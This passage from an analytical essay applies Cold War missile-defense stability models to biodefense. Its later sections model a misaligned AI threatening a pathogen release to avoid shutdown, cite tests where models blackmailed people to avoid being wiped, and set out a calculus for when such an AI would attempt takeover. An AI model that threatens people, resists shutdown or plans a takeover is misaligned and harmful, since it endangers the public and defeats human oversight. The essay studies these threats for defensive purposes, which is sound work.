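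The same study tested a different prediction on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and found that war was more likely when governments paid higher interest on their debts. Higher interest makes it harder for a rising state to borrow today to compensate a declining rival, a way of keeping the peace discussed in the last section. It also makes wars more expensive to fight, which might be expected to make them less likely.

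### The selection problem

Case histories overrepresent closing windows that led to war, and more archival work won't remove this bias. Historians keep returning to the causes of wars, while a decision not to attack may leave only a memo or no record at all. Suppose historians found a closing window behind ten wars. If there were only 20 such windows in the period, half of them led to war and the danger is grave, but if there were 500, only one in fifty did. Historians can't tell which is true by studying the ten wars alone.

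This makes build-ups seem more provocative than they are, but another selection effect works in the opposite direction. States have good reason to avoid build-ups that their rivals would see and attack, as the last section explained and *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* also argues. Those build-ups never enter the record, and the visible ones that go ahead are more often ones the builder expected to be safe. A largely peaceful record could therefore reflect builders' caution as much as rivals' restraint. Governments that don't know whether a misaligned AI is watching can't choose their biodefense projects this way, so rivals' past restraint should reassure them less.

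Leaders' statements about time also call for some caution. Sugiyama and Moltke were both arguing for war, and saying "now or never" could help them persuade hesitant colleagues. The Japanese naval forecasts are better evidence because they gave quantities that the planners had reason to get right.

### Has a biodefense programme ever hastened an attack?

There seems to be no documented case of anyone launching a biological attack early because defenses against it were improving, even though governments have built such defenses publicly. After 2001, for example, the United States announced that it was buying enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and no one is known to have released smallpox before the vaccine arrived.

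The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, were allegedly sent to revive interest in a biodefense programme rather than to preempt one. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who feared that the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on was failing. He died before he could stand trial, and others have disputed the case against him.

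The absence of a hastened attack is only limited reassurance, because there have been few opportunities to test whether build-ups provoke one. A state or group would need to have a working biological weapon, intend to use it and be monitoring the other side's vaccine orders. Very few have ever met all three conditions at once.

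## Did missile defenses make a nuclear first strike more tempting?

Strategists have studied missile defense more closely than any other defensive build-up that might provoke an attack. They have relied mostly on calculation, because neither superpower ever built a missile defense large enough to stop a major nuclear strike.

The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other by threatening to retaliate. Each kept enough weapons safe from surprise attack to destroy the other afterwards, so neither could gain by attacking. Missile defenses can weaken this deterrence because they work much better against the missiles that survive a first strike than against a full attack.

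Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them has a shield that can stop 300. If its rival fires all 1,000, 700 land. But if the shielded country strikes first and destroys all but 300 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop the rest.

The shield therefore protects its owner only if the owner attacks first. The rival's leaders know this too. If they wait, they may lose any ability to retaliate, so they have a reason to fire while they still have all their warheads. In a crisis, each side might attack for fear that the other is about to, even if neither wants a war.

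Fetter (1994) argued in *Strategic Defenses* that if a shield meant only for accidents and rogue officers could stop missiles launched by a deranged submarine commander, it could also stop the same missiles launched in retaliation. He added that a shield might do harm merely by looking capable of cancelling a rival's deterrent, because the rival might then refuse to reduce its arsenal.

### Putting a number on the temptation

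Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who joined the think tank RAND in 1982, explains in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008) that the usual test of deterrence had long bothered him. Analysts compared what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with what it would suffer if it did nothing. Almost any American arsenal passed that test, since nuclear war is far worse than peace. But leaders in a crisis may no longer believe that doing nothing will bring peace, and may instead compare striking first with striking second.

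Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) built a method around that comparison in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, and RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989) turned it into a numerical index. The method covers only the weapons and how ready they are. Kent knew that stress, false information and misread intentions could also turn a crisis into a war, but he did not think anyone could quantify them.

The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

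C = D + λ(1 − E)

where D is the share of what that side values that the war destroys, and E is the same share for its enemy. The second term is a penalty for damage that the enemy escapes. Kent set λ at 0.3 because he expected each side to care more about protecting itself than about hurting the other. If both sides lose 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

If C₁ is the cost of striking first and C₂ the cost of striking second, the stability index is

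(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, while an index near 0 means at least one side could come through the war almost unharmed if it struck first.

Applying this to the warhead example takes a few more assumptions. The attacker aims 500 warheads at the victim's weapons and 500 at its cities and industry. The 500 aimed at weapons destroy 700 warheads, because one hit can destroy several on the same missile or in the same port. The victim then fires its remaining 300 at the attacker's cities and industry. The shield can stop up to 300 warheads, but only those aimed at cities and industry.

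*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) models the damage from a strike as 1 − e^(−n/T), where n is the number of warheads that land and T reflects the number of valuable targets. Each extra warhead does less damage than the one before, because the attacker hits the most valuable targets first. If T is 500, then 200 warheads destroy 33% of what a country values, 300 destroy 45% and 500 destroy 63%.

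| | Cost of striking first | Cost of striking second | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, with no shields | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The country with a shield | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Its rival, with no shield | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

When the shielded country strikes first, it suffers no damage and destroys 63% of what its rival values, so its only cost is the penalty of 0.3 × 0.37, or 0.11. When it strikes second, 200 warheads reach its cities and industry, and its cost rises to 0.49. The shield cuts the stability index from about 0.50 to about 0.16.

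The last column shows the threshold probability of enemy attack for striking first. Kent reasoned that the expected cost of waiting is the probability of an enemy attack, p, multiplied by the cost of striking second, C₂. Striking first therefore has the lower expected cost when pC₂ is greater than C₁, or when p is greater than C₁/C₂. Without shields, each country would have to think an enemy attack at least 70% likely before striking first made sense, while the shielded country would have to think it only 22% likely.

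Its rival's threshold stays at about 70%. But the rival now has more reason to expect an attack. The shielded country knows this, so it also has more reason to expect an attack from the rival. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

The index depends on several judgment calls, and Kent used it to compare one set of forces with another, not to measure how safe the world was. In Canavan's calculations for 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, the choice of index mattered more than the weight given to enemy damage, which made little difference. Some Russian analysts looked only at the cost of striking second, and Canavan reported that this could give results that conflicted strongly with those from the ratio.

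### What the shield protects

A shield over missile silos has a different effect from a shield over cities. Suppose the shield in the example stops 300 of the 500 warheads aimed at its owner's weapons, and none of those aimed at cities. The owner would still have 720 warheads after an attack, and would use them to retaliate. The rival would then lose 0.87 by attacking first and 0.80 by waiting, so it would do better to wait. The owner would also be less tempted to strike first, because its cities would be open to retaliation.

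Supporters of missile defense in the 1980s relied partly on this effect. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that defenses would make a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces and command centers ineffective and risky. It also argued that Soviet planners would be cautious, since military planners tend to assume the worst and so would overestimate how well the shield worked.

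Other measures that protect weapons from attack have the same stabilizing effect. Kent and his colleagues found that American and Soviet forces in the late 1980s gave neither side much reason to strike first, and that cutting the number of weapons would do little to increase stability. Whether the weapons could survive an attack mattered more. Kent recommended sending submarines to sea and readying bombers early in a crisis. This makes the weapons harder to destroy, so the enemy gains less by attacking them, even though it looks like preparation for war. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, thought the importance of survivable weapons was the main lesson of all such calculations and was self-evident.

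### The dangerous middle

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defense that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Reagan wanted American survival to stop depending on Soviet restraint. Supporters also claimed that strong defenses would make the nuclear relationship more stable, but Kent doubted this.

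In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) studied the years when missile shields would be incomplete. They described each shield by the number of missile warheads it could stop. A country has "assured survival" if its shield can stop every warhead its enemy has. It has "conditional survival" if its shield can stop only the warheads the enemy would have left after being struck first, so it can protect itself from missiles only by attacking first.

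In an example from Kent's memoir, each side has a shield that can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 missile warheads, 5,000 of which can destroy missile silos. The United States has 5,000, only 1,500 of which can destroy silos, but it keeps 3,000 on submarines at sea, where the Soviet Union cannot hit them.

If the United States strikes first, the Soviet shield stops all 1,500 warheads aimed at silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with its full 7,000, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of its warheads get past the American shield and leave the United States with 800 warheads in silos and 3,000 at sea. The United States retaliates with these 3,800, and the Soviet shield stops them all.

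Although the two shields were identical, only the Soviet Union gained a reason to attack, because it had enough silo-destroying warheads to get some past the American shield. The United States had too few to get any past the Soviet one. The example leaves out bombers, which a missile shield does not stop. Kent concluded that the United States would have to depend heavily on its bombers during the transition.

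Kent and Thaler later calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet shields. Stability was fairly high when neither side had a shield and when both had very strong ones. It was lowest in between, when the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000. Kent called this area a "sinkhole". When he presented the chart to a senior official in the SDI programme, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed to a spot near the lowest point.

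Kent and DeValk found that the United States could reach assured survival without passing through a period in which either side had a strong reason to attack, if the defenses could survive an attack. The prospects were worse if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos without better protecting their own missiles. Vulnerable defenses add a reason to strike first, because an attacker who can disable them in the first hour faces no defenses afterwards.

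The pace of building also mattered. Kent estimated that, with the forces of the 1980s, the United States would have to build its shield almost twice as fast as the Soviet Union to avoid the larger danger zone, where the Soviet Union could survive only by striking first. Soviet leaders would have had little reason to accept that schedule.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned similar concerns into conditions for building missile defenses. In a speech in February 1985, he said the defenses would have to survive an attack and be "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition means that adding defense must cost less than adding the weapons to overcome it, because otherwise a rival would build more missiles.

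Nitze's cost condition was hard to meet. A 1960s study led by Kent had found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American damage-limiting system with a larger attack, and that this would cost less than the defense. Such thinking contributed to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the two countries agreed to keep their missile defenses very small.

The RAND index measures the incentive for a preemptive attack but not a preventive one, because it compares striking first with striking second on a given day. It gives a high score to a world in which only one country has a strong missile defense, since the unprotected country would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second, and so would gain little by hurrying in a crisis. But a country that expected to end up unprotected might prefer to attack years earlier, while its rival's defense was still unfinished.

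### Can a small shield be safe?

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that large nationwide defenses would generally make a first strike more tempting if the superpowers built them to counter each other's missiles. But they thought a lower level of defense might stop accidental launches, unauthorized launches and attacks by smaller nuclear powers without adding to that temptation. A few dozen interceptors make little difference to a retaliation of several thousand warheads. The first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative, as then planned, seemed to exceed the safe level.

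Fetter was less hopeful, because he thought a small shield would have to be nearly perfect to be worth building. If a rogue submarine launched 100 warheads and the shield stopped 90, the other ten could destroy New York, Chicago and Washington. He set the standard at 99%, which two independent layers could reach if each stopped 90% of the warheads that reached it. He estimated that this would take about 1,000 interceptors in space and 500 on the ground.

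A system of that size could do far more than stop an attack from a rogue submarine. Orbiting interceptors are spread around the Earth, so only a few are close enough to reach missiles launched from a single point. Many more can reach missiles launched from bases across Russia, and Fetter calculated that the system could engage about six times as many missiles launched this way. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack also can't fire everything at once, so its retaliation would arrive unevenly. Fetter concluded that a shield designed for 100 warheads might be able to stop thousands.

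He did not think the existing balance was fragile. He estimated that, at the force levels the United States and Russia had agreed to by 1992, either could retaliate after a surprise attack and kill 60 to 100 million people. He objected that a shield could cast doubt on the threat of retaliation, which kept the two sides from attacking.

Fetter and the RAND analysts agreed that a small enough shield does little harm, but disagreed about whether it would be useful. Its usefulness depends on what the public would accept. A government that promises to protect every city needs a much larger system than one that only wants to improve its chances of stopping a single stray missile.

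### Would finished shields be safer?

Kent thought that the world could be stable if both sides had complete shields, with little reason to strike first or build more weapons. The political scientist Charles Glaser disagreed. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), he assumed that the shields worked and argued that the result could still be worse than mutual vulnerability.

He worried mainly that such a world could easily change. If two countries have 1,000 warheads each and no shields, an extra 50 warheads make almost no difference, because each can already destroy the other. If both have shields that stop exactly 1,000 warheads, an extra 50 would let one country destroy 50 targets while remaining safe itself. Each side would therefore have to watch constantly for small improvements in the other's weapons and would have strong reasons to seek its own. Glaser also worried that leaders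 who had less to fear from nuclear war might be more willing to fight a conventional one.

The dispute depends largely on how much spare capacity the defenses have. A country that can stop 3,000 warheads when its rival has 1,000 needn't panic if the rival adds 50 more. If Nitze's cost condition holds, the country can also restore its margin for less than its rival spends on reducing it. If missiles are cheaper than interceptors, the margin will keep shrinking and Glaser's fear looks well founded.

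### Why a temptation may not lead to a strike

An advantage in striking first gives leaders a reason to prefer striking first to striking second, but they usually have better options than either. Robert Powell made this point in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989). In his account, a leader in a crisis can attack, keep up the pressure or back down. Backing down may be humiliating, but it is usually better than a nuclear war, even for the side that strikes first. A leader who fears an attack can therefore back down instead of striking first, as long as backing down would end the crisis.

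Powell's later bargaining model supports the same conclusion. In the model, the more war destroys of what the countries are fighting over, the larger a first-strike advantage must be to make peace impossible. If war destroys more than half, the advantage would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Nuclear war between unprotected countries would easily destroy more than half. A good shield weakens this safeguard because it lets the attacker expect less destruction.

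Leaders may also attack for reasons that these calculations leave out. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, sketched many scenarios in which a national leader might plausibly order a first strike. In most of them, the leader acted out of desperation and fatalism rather than calculation, having become convinced that total war was inevitable and imminent or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. Such a leader will not see backing down as a way out, so Powell's reassurance no longer applies.

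Davis thought it would help to keep reminding leaders that a first strike could not save their country. Leaders who trusted a missile shield might stop believing that. He also expected most political leaders to distrust technical calculations and to value their homeland too much to gamble with it, though he was less sure how they would behave under the stress of a nuclear crisis.

No country has launched a nuclear first strike since 1945. This is good evidence that leaders are very reluctant to start a nuclear war, but weak evidence about whether shields make a first strike more tempting, because neither Washington nor Moscow has had a shield anywhere near the sinkhole levels that worried Kent. The 1972 treaty limited each side's defenses for 30 years, and SDI never led to a nationwide shield. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, it built a system with a few dozen interceptors,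 mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

### Golden Dome and the replies to it

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a shield against missiles from all of America's adversaries, including Russia and China. Earlier administrations had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter those two. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has revived the argument over SDI.

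In *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg (2026) supports the programme and describes the belief that missile defenses are destabilizing as a dated Cold War notion. Robert Peters (2026) calls that belief a myth in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper.

Peters' best argument is that missile defenses discourage small attacks. An enemy might fire a handful of missiles at an undefended United States to frighten it out of a war, hoping for a limited response. Against a good shield, the enemy would need to launch dozens or hundreds of missiles to hit the same few targets, and Washington would almost certainly treat that as a major attack. The RAND index compares all-out exchanges, so it doesn't measure this benefit.

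He also argues that the old theory was about two countries. The United States now faces two large nuclear rivals, which might together destroy enough of its weapons to make a first strike attractive, even if neither could alone. He thinks the United States may need a shield in that case to keep its ability to retaliate. This is a reason to protect weapons and command centers, but it doesn't show that a shield over the whole country would be safe.

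Peters is less convincing when he says that a shield is stabilizing because it makes an enemy's strike less likely to work. That argument covers only the enemy's reasons for attacking. In the warhead example, the shield mainly increases its owner's temptation to strike first, and Peters also wants the United States to add more nuclear strike weapons. He replies that the United States had a large nuclear advantage early in the Cold War and did not use it. This is a fair point about American restraint, but Russian and Chinese leaders would have to trust that the restraint would last. Peters accepts that a country able to win by striking first may look threatening to its weaker rivals.

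Russia and China have objected to American missile defenses for decades and criticized Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025. So far they have responded by building weapons. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new ones, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as an answer to America's withdrawal from the 1972 treaty. Russia announced new tests of both in October 2025. The US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads was in the low 200s in 2020 and that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024.

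It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to missile defense. China's expansion was well under way before Trump announced Golden Dome, and Peters points out that both countries were adding long-range missiles while American defenses remained small. He also suspects that their complaints are partly for show, since they are building missile defenses themselves. He quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." Putin may have wanted his weapons anyway, and he had his own reasons to blame Washington for them.

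Still, building more weapons is a much safer response to a rival's shield than attacking before the shield is finished, and it can undo much of the danger. In the warhead example, the unshielded country could put another 300 warheads on submarines at sea. It would then have 600 warheads left after a first strike, and 300 would get past the shield, as many as would have landed without it.

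## How far does the missile-defense lesson carry over to biodefense?

A country fears its rival's missile shield because the shield could take away its ability to retaliate. Biodefenses could similarly take away a misaligned AI's deterrent, but only if the AI relies on a biological threat to stop people from shutting it down.

Suppose an AI has told a government that it will release a pathogen if anyone touches its servers. People expect to lose 60% of what they value in a release and 30% if they leave the AI running, so they leave it alone. Hardening then reduces the expected loss from a release by ten percentage points a year. After three years the two losses are equal, and beyond that point people do better to shut the AI down and accept the attack. The AI can work out that date as well as they can. If only the threat keeps it running, it has to use the threat or find some other protection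 before then.

In tests, AI models have already made threats to avoid shutdown, though not biological threats. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 major models in simulated scenarios, and some resorted to blackmail. One threatened to reveal an extramarital affair unless the person involved cancelled a plan to wipe the model at 5pm. The scenarios left models no other way to pursue their goals, so they don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

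### A poor weapon for making threats

Biological weapons are badly suited to deterrence. Koblentz (2004) made this argument about states in *Pathogens as Weapons*. A nuclear weapon's effects are immediate and predictable, while a pathogen's are delayed, variable and impossible to test realistically. Defenses against pathogens also exist, and Koblentz thought they might undermine deterrence even without being fully deployed, because knowing they were available could be enough to make a state doubt its own threat.

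In the example, if people think the pathogen has only an even chance of working, the expected loss from defying the AI is already 30% today, and the threat barely protects the AI.

Biological weapons are also hard to use as a deterrent because a threat deters only those who know about it, and revealing the weapon helps the other side prepare. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and its commanders had orders to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel learned of this only in 1995, so the reserve could not have deterred them during the war. Koblentz also cites reports that North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would restrain the United States, even though the United States did not know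 about the weapons.

Koblentz was replying to the political scientist Susan Martin, who expected biological weapons to let even small states deter major powers. Her argument may be stronger for an AI that could design a pathogen for which no vaccine exists, since learning about the pathogen would help defenders less. They could still wear respirators, which work against unidentified pathogens.

If an AI keeps its weapon secret, the weapon doesn't deter people from shutting it down, so better biodefenses can't make them more willing to do so. The AI might plan to reveal the weapon if someone catches it misbehaving, and better biodefenses would then make that threat less effective. But an AI that has no biological threat to make, and doesn't expect to need one, can't lose protection this way. Better biodefenses affect it only by lowering the chance that a biological attack would succeed.

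Even an AI that is about to lose its ability to threaten people with a pathogen may gain little by releasing it. A nuclear first strike can destroy many of the enemy's weapons within an hour, whereas people usually fall ill several days after infection. If the AI has announced its threat, people will also know whom to blame. And as long as the AI depends on servers that people can destroy, releasing the pathogen would save it only if that kept people away from the servers.

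Iraq in 1991 is probably the closest historical test. It had biological warheads and was losing a war, and the United States had vaccinated some of its own troops against Iraq's two main biological agents. Iraq did not use the warheads, even during strikes intended to topple the regime (Malet and Rogers, *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, 2010). But Iraq's leaders had to fear nuclear retaliation, and they survived the war without using their last resort. An AI facing permanent shutdown might be less restrained.

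### Who chooses the moment

In the Cold War studies, the most dangerous missile defenses were those that protected a country only if it attacked first. Some biodefenses also favor the side that moves first. Respirators protect people only while they are wearing them, and Koblentz noted that masks would work against a surprise attack only if defenders could detect it in real time, which they could not do when he was writing. But a government that has scheduled a shutdown for Monday can tell everyone to wear their respirators from Sunday.

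The United States prepared in this way before invading Iraq in 2003. In December 2002 it began a smallpox vaccination campaign. The campaign reached more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it was meant to cover. Iraq turned out to have no stockpile of biological weapons, so the campaign did not test whether such preparations provoke an early attack.

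An AI would probably notice if a whole country put on respirators, and might take it as a sign that it was about to be shut down, which would give it a reason to attack preemptively. But the respirators would already have made the attack less likely to succeed, much as sending submarines to sea does in a nuclear crisis.

Filtered buildings don't have this bias if the filters are always on. They protect people equally well against a surprise attack and against retaliation, so their owners gain no special advantage by attacking first. For this reason, Koblentz considered them the most practical form of physical protection, although their cost made them rare outside the military.

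### Could an attacker disable the defenses?

Kent and DeValk worried about missile defenses that an attacker could disable. Respirators that people keep at home are much harder to destroy, because an attacker would have to search millions of homes to eliminate 100 million of them. The model that Snyder-Beattie showed to 80,000 Hours is a single piece of silicone with replaceable filters. It can be stored for about 20 years, and one set of filters lasts six months.

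Central stockpiles are more exposed. Snyder-Beattie suggested that philanthropists could store about 30 million respirators for essential workers who would have to go outside in a catastrophe, and leave them on the workers' doorsteps when a pandemic began. Until then, the respirators would sit in warehouses. The plan would also depend on delivery companies being able to operate in an emergency.

Factories matter most while the stockpile is still small. Losing the main respirator plant in the first year of a programme could leave most people unprotected, while losing it after the last delivery might make little difference for years. An attacker that wants to sabotage the programme therefore has a reason to act early, whatever it expects to happen to its own weapons.

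Detection systems and vaccines are harder to protect. A country might rely on a few sequencing centers to identify new pathogens and a few factories to make vaccines. As Koblentz explains, vaccination helps only if defenders know which pathogen they face, have the right vaccine and have time to give it to the people at risk. An attacker may need to disrupt only one of these steps.

A simple fan and filter needs only electricity, but someone might be able to switch off a building's networked ventilation system remotely. Shulman expects AIs with little equipment to favor cyberattacks, so networked defenses may be weakest against the attacker considered here. Snyder-Beattie described a simpler backup, propylene glycol, a germ-killing vapor that people can spread with a humidifier or even a damp towel. He expects it to cut airborne pathogens only about thirtyfold because air moves in and out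 of real rooms.

Vaccines do badly on Nitze's condition that adding defense should cost less than overcoming it. Koblentz estimated that a new biodefense vaccine would cost $300 million to $400 million and take eight to ten years to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon would take two or three. Respirators do much better. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that they could cost $10 each, or 50 cents per person for each year of storage. The same respirator can also protect against different pathogens, so an attacker who develops a second one doesn't force defenders to buy more equipment, as a country can by building more missiles to overwhelm a missile shield.

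### Only one side needs the shield

Both superpowers had cities to protect, and each could build missile defenses. An AI can't catch a disease, so it doesn't need biodefenses and people can't threaten it with a pathogen. This rules out a race in which each side worries that the other will finish its biodefenses first. The situation is more like the warhead example, where only one side had defenses and the other had more reason to expect an attack.

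People can still threaten to cut off an AI's electricity or its supply of new chips. As long as the AI depends on people for these, it also has a reason not to start a pandemic.

Biodefenses could weaken that reason. Suppose a government protects power-station crews before everyone else and has them live at their plants during an emergency, as Snyder-Beattie suggests. The electricity would stay on through a pandemic, so an AI that released a pathogen would do itself less harm. But the crews could also cut power to the AI's servers, which might be impossible if most of the workers were sick or dead. Protecting them makes an attack less attractive overall if people know where the AI is running and are willing to turn it off. If the AI is well hidden, the crews may keep it running.

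An AI with a good chance of taking over by other means may even benefit from biodefenses. Shulman described to Patel a scenario in which AIs secretly gain control of their own servers and then behave well while people build more computers and robots for them. A natural pandemic would interrupt that work, so such an AI would have reason to want its builders healthy.

### Suspicion

Biodefense can also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm themselves in response. Jervis argued that the dilemma is less severe when defense has the advantage, because states can then protect themselves without greatly endangering others. Malet and Rogers doubt that his argument applies to biological weapons, because developing vaccines and treatments requires work with the pathogens.

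Governments have often left the limits of this work unclear. When President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, the order carrying out his decision still permitted research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where necessary for defense. It did not specify which research qualified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment*. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own weapons program soon afterwards, partly because it believed American biodefense was a cover for weapons work.

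Similar doubts arose in September 2001, when the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small facility able to produce biological agents and tested Soviet-designed bomblets. The agencies said the projects were defensive and legal. Koblentz writes that the projects' capabilities and secrecy raised questions at home and abroad about America's commitment to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

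States can also overestimate a programme that barely exists. During the Second World War, the Allies greatly overestimated the threat of German biological weapons, although Hitler had forbidden his scientists to develop them. Koblentz reports that this fear led the Allies to start crash programmes for weapons as well as defenses.

The United States expanded its biodefense research again after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion and said more than 1,000 high-security laboratories were working on pathogens. It argued that the expansion might have made a bioterrorist attack more likely and international cooperation harder. The allegation that an army biodefense scientist sent the anthrax letters gives some support to the claim about attacks, but it is hard to know how many attacks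 the research may have discouraged.

These objections apply mainly to research on pathogens. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* contrasts practical measures, such as equipping medical facilities and monitoring disease, with "threat assessment", which it considers less credible as defensive work. In threat assessment, scientists explore how a microbe might become a weapon so they can prepare for it. Masks and air filters are easier to trust than vaccines or threat assessment because a factory can make them without handling a dangerous pathogen, and nobody can use them to infect people.

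Biodefenses such as respirators could help an attacker, since a country planning to release a contagious disease would want to protect its own population first. A rival might therefore find a sudden, secret purchase of 300 million respirators alarming. Koblentz recommends being open about defensive programs and making new defenses available internationally. Sharing respirators would address this particular fear, because the rival would be protected too.

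A misaligned AI has no reason to fear that a pathogen laboratory is preparing a weapon against it. It might suspect that people are buying respirators to shut it down safely, but there are many other reasons to buy them, such as influenza and terrorism. Pathogen research is a greater concern because it adds to the dangerous material and expertise that an attacker might obtain and may lead other governments to do similar research.

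### What is left of the missile lesson

Kent and DeValk's warning about vulnerable defenses applies to biodefense with little change. Defenses that work best for the side that chooses the timing are also a danger in biodefense, although filters that run all the time avoid this problem. An AI faces pressure to use a biological threat before losing it only if it relies on such a threat, or expects to, and could improve its position by carrying it out.

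The two-sided race does not carry over to biodefense. Nor does the assumption that an attacker can always overwhelm a defense by building more of the same weapon. For an AI that has made no threat and expects no imminent shutdown, the remaining danger is the preventive motive. The AI would have to decide whether its falling chance of success with a pathogen was reason enough to attack now, given everything else it expected to change.

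## When would a misaligned AI act now rather than wait?

A misaligned AI would have to choose when to act even if nobody built biodefenses. Waiting may improve its chance of success, but its developers may replace it before it acts.

### Three options

The AI can strike now, wait and strike later, or never strike. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p₁ is its chance of success if it strikes now.
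- p₂ is its chance of success if it strikes later.
- s is the chance that it is still in place when the later date comes.
- r is what peace is worth to it, on a scale where a successful takeover counts as 1 and a failed one as 0.

If its developers replace the AI while it waits, the outcome is worth r to the AI. Striking now is worth p₁, waiting is worth s·p₂ + (1 − s)·r, and never striking is worth r.

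r is also the chance of success above which the AI would gamble on takeover. An AI with r = 0.10 would prefer peace to a 5% chance of takeover but would give up peace for a 15% chance. An AI that dreaded failure, or already had most of what it wanted, would have a higher r.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.50, s = 0.8 and r = 0.10. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42, more than twice the 0.20 from striking now, so the AI waits. If its chance of staying in place (s) is only 0.2, waiting is worth 0.18 and the AI strikes now, even though no one has built any defense.

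An AI that prefers striking now to peace, and whose chance would improve with time, does better to strike now than to wait when

s < (p₁ − r)/(p₂ − r)

The numerator is how much the AI would gain over peace by attacking today, and the denominator is how much it would gain by attacking later. In the illustration, the fraction is 0.10/0.40, so the AI attacks now if it has less than a 25% chance of lasting until the later date.

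| | Strike now | Wait | Never strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Wait |
| Replacement likely (s = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Strike now |
| Little to gain by waiting (p₂ = 0.21) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | Strike now |
| Weak AI (p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.05) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Never strike |

In the third row, waiting would slightly improve the AI's odds if it stayed in place, but not by enough to justify a one-in-five risk of replacement. The weak AI in the last row wouldn't attack today even if it were certain to be replaced tomorrow, because peace is worth more to it than a 1% chance of success.

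### How long to wait

An AI would usually have more than two dates to choose from. Suppose the AI in the base case can strike immediately or after any number of six-month periods, and has an 80% chance of lasting through each period.

| When it plans to strike | Chance of success if still in place | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.20 |
| After 6 months | 30% | 0.26 |
| After 12 months | 40% | 0.29 |
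| After 18 months | 45% | 0.28 |
| After 24 months | 48% | 0.26 |

The AI's best plan is to strike after 12 months, even though its chance of success would still be rising. Waiting another six months would raise that chance too little to justify the risk of being replaced. Without that risk, the AI would wait until its chance of success peaked at 48%.

An AI that makes an attempt might therefore be less capable than people would expect if they assumed it would wait until it was sure to win. It could still be worse than people at many tasks and make some of the odd mistakes that today's language models make. Precautions that would be useless against a far more intelligent opponent might be enough to stop it.

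The AI might also miscalculate. If the AI in the base case believed its current chance of taking over was 45% instead of 20%, but was right about everything else, it would attack immediately. An AI with a real chance of taking over would probably understand the world well, so gross errors are less likely. But skill at programming or science doesn't guarantee good judgment about when to risk its own future, because training may give it little practice at that. Among many misaligned AIs, some would probably act too early by their own standards and others too late.

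### Early and late takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed this choice with Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin suggested that AIs gain by waiting because their share of the economy and their hard power will grow. He said a particular set of models might still act early because it expects models with other goals to replace it.

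Greenblatt gave three further reasons an AI might hurry. It might worry about rival AIs. It might worry that people were getting organized, either because they had gotten enough useful work from AIs or because something had frightened them into a strong response. Or it might be impatient, for example because it wants to reach the stars now and people are slowing everything down.

A rival AI lowers s because the rival could take control first. Better safety measures lower p₂, as biodefenses would. In the base case, p₂ would have to drop from 50% to below 22.5% before the AI acted now, so a modest improvement in safety wouldn't lead it to do so. Impatience makes a later success worth less than an immediate one. To act now, the AI in the base case would have to be very impatient, valuing later success at less than 45% of success today.

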